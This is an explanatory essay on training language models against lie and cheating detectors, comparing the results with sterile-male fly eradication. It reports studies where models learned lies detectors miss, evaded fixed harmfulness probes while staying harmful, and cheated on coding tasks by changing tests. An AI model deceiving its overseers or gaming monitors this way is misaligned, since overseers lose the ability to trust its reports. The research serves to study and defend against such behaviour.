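Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated a cheap labeller, who preferred lies to the truth, and an expensive one, who preferred the truth but saw only the answers that the detector flagged. A missed lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. The chance that the labels favoured the lie in a pair was

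e^(lie's score) / (e^(lie's score) + e^(truth's score)),

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. (The paper prints 5% for caught lies, but its own formula gives 12%.)

They then trained models on these preferences with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how the labellers would score an answer. The language model then writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores above the average of the eight.

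The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Before this training, the model gave deceptive answers about 22% of the time. The third column describes the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught | Penalty for moving away | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Default | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | Default | 93% |
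| GRPO | About 70% | Less than half the default | About 90%, nearly all undetected |
| GRPO | About 70% | Strongest tested | Close to zero |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% |
| DPO | About 90% | Any strength tested | Under 10% |

Another model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a deception rate of 8% from one of 93%, but small differences between conditions may be due to errors in GPT-4o's judgements.

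The 93% result is striking because the labels in that condition favoured the truth in about 62% of pairs. If a detector catches a share d of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector scores 2 − 3d on average. When d is 57%, that is 0.29, well below the score of 1 for telling the truth. Indiscriminate lying scores higher than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies, so the model must have learned to favour the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

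Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations as that model processed each answer. The model in training could change those activations only by writing a different answer. Their result therefore shows that training can produce lies a detector misses, but not that the model learned to disguise its own internal activity.

### Exploration, detection and the starting model

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms mainly to exploration. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model generates. GRPO samples new answers throughout training and compares their scores. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model has fewer chances to learn which lies go undetected. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration because the algorithms also differ in other ways. For example, only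 GRPO uses a separate reward model.

A higher detection rate leaves fewer missed lies in the labelled data, so the reward model has fewer examples to learn from when picking up what missed lies have in common. Cundy and Gleave examined this with a more precise reward model. When the detector caught 88% of lies, this reward model recognised about 35% of the missed ones, and the language model trained with it lied about a quarter of the time. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model recognised 55% of the missed lies, and the language model lied about 90% of the time. They doubted that the reward model's improvement alone could explain such a large increase in lying.

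The detection rate at which models switched from honesty to deception is uncertain. The paper gives it as about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places for the standard reward model, and results varied between runs. Catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful answers. The detector caught about 91% of lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of truthful answers, but it had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers to catch over 99% of lies.

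The third factor is how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. GRPO maximises

R − β × KL,

where R is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. A larger β holds the model closer. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, the organisation behind it, notes that developers usually see this penalty as a way to prevent overfitting or garbled language. Here it also helped to keep the model honest.

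If training fully maximised this quantity, each answer's probability would be proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(R/β). A lie the detector misses scores 1 more than the truth, so training would multiply its odds relative to the truth by e^(1/β). The table applies this to a model that, before training, tells a few undetectable lies and otherwise tells the truth.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of lies, starting at 0.1% | Final share of lies, starting at 5% |
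|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 28% |

When β is small, undetected lies take over even if they start out very rare, but when it is larger, the outcome depends much more on how often the model told such lies before training. The table assumes that the reward model scores every answer correctly, but it was less accurate when missed lies were rare. That may be why β made much less difference when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

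### Studies from 2026

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the GRPO experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted β during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. They ran few experiments on the largest model, but the downward trend was still clear when they left it out.

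This counts against the worry that more capable models would exploit the detector better. At lower detection rates, the larger models' reward models did learn more of the labellers' preference for undetected lies, but larger models also tended to be more honest before reinforcement learning began. Even so, 14% is a lot of undetected deception for a detector that caught 99% of the lies in its original data.

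False alarms may be the main practical obstacle. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used detectors trained on a different dataset from the model's, Qwen models lied undetected about as rarely as before. But detectors set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* reports a more direct method, which adjusts a model's parameters to lower the detector's score on the model's activations. The researchers kept refitting the detector as the model changed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its honesty on MASK, which tests whether answers given under pressure contradict the model's stated beliefs. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear detector and to 0.75 with several linear detectors together. The model kept its general abilities, and a detector fitted after training could still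 separate honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly.

The test used only 100 questions, and the researchers picked the version of each model that scored best on it, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. But an increase from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large for that to be the only cause.

The same researchers took models that complied with dangerous requests and trained them using harmfulness detectors. Detectors that were not updated soon registered almost no harmfulness, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with continually updated detectors reduced harmful answers, although many of the replacements were garbled or off topic.

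However, a fixed detector does not always fail. Prasad and colleagues rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model for correcting its own false claims, using detectors that read a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer mistakes initially, and the rest from prompting it to correct claims that a detector had flagged. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a more truthful model than the 58% reduction alone would be.

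In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cheating on programming tasks, such as changing a test instead of fixing the code. They told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, then trained it with a reward of 1 for passing minus λ times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. They compared their own detector with one that reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully.

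| Penalty strength, λ | Cheating among passing solutions, Jiang and colleagues' detector | Cheating among passing solutions, question-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 16% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 2–4% |

Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions involved cheating. With a penalty (λ) of 0.5, a solution that cheats and gets caught still earns about 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest attempt that fails. With a penalty of 2, it earns −1, less than an honest failure. Strong penalties also increased honest passes, from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32% with Jiang and colleagues' detector, which remained accurate as the model changed.

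### How the fly cases compare

A wild female can avoid sterile males only if something distinguishes them from wild ones. In training, the corresponding difference is between the lies a detector catches and those it misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what happens without such a cue, using another programming task in which a 4-billion-parameter model could cheat. They simulated imperfect detectors by randomly reversing correct verdicts, so nothing about a solution could predict an error. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training.

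A real detector's errors depend on the examples used to train it, so they are more like the shared habits of males from one factory than the lethal mutations in sperm, which vary at random. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) checks published detectors, including one trained on DolusChat, for spurious correlations, which are features that happen to accompany lies in the training data. Updating a detector is a little like rotating factory strains to make evasion harder.

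Selection also needs variation, and in Bull and Gomulkiewicz's model the population's fate depended on how common avoiding females were at the start. Similarly, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that models that told more undetected lies before reinforcement learning generally told more afterwards. This is a correlation across their training runs, since they did not set the starting rates deliberately. The relationship might still be causal, because the table for β shows that the penalty preserves some of the starting model's habits.

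A language model has much more variation to draw on, though, because it can write new answers at every step, whereas wild females in a short programme depend mostly on genetic differences already in the population. The closest thing in the fly models to the β penalty is migration from untreated areas, which dilutes the gene for avoidance. Both work against a new trait only if it is rare at the source.

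Strong but incomplete pressure was dangerous in both the fly model and language model training. GRPO produced mostly deceptive models when the detector caught 57% of lies and mostly honest ones when it caught 95%. Similarly, in the fly model, releasing slightly more sterile males made the population go extinct instead of recovering. More pressure works for different reasons in the two cases, because adding sterile males eventually leaves the females that avoid them without enough wild mates, whereas a better detector leaves the reward model with too few successful lies to learn from.

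The size of the penalty matters independently of the detection rate. In Wong and colleagues' task, light penalties did not stop the cheating, but under one of the heaviest, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Sterile males have no comparable side effect, because an eradication programme has no useful behaviour to preserve in the flies.

The comparison is weakest in how avoidance is rewarded. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie scores 2 and the truth scores 1, so training rewards the lie directly each time it succeeds. A female who avoids a sterile male gets no immediate reward. She benefits only if she finds a wild male and leaves surviving daughters, and her trait spreads only if they inherit it. Her advantage also lasts only while the releases continue, whereas lying would be rewarded even more without a detector, because the cheap labeller prefers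 lies.

Lying could grow from 22% to 93% because it was directly rewarded, but a detector can also fail when the unwanted behaviour earns no direct reward. In the harmfulness experiments with fixed detectors, nothing rewarded the models for harmful answers. The harmful behaviour persisted because training had led the models to pass the detector without removing the behaviour itself.

A model can also earn a good score by doing what its trainers want, while a wild female cannot serve both her own reproduction and the programme. Making honest attempts succeed more often can therefore reduce cheating even without a detector. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of their programming problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%.
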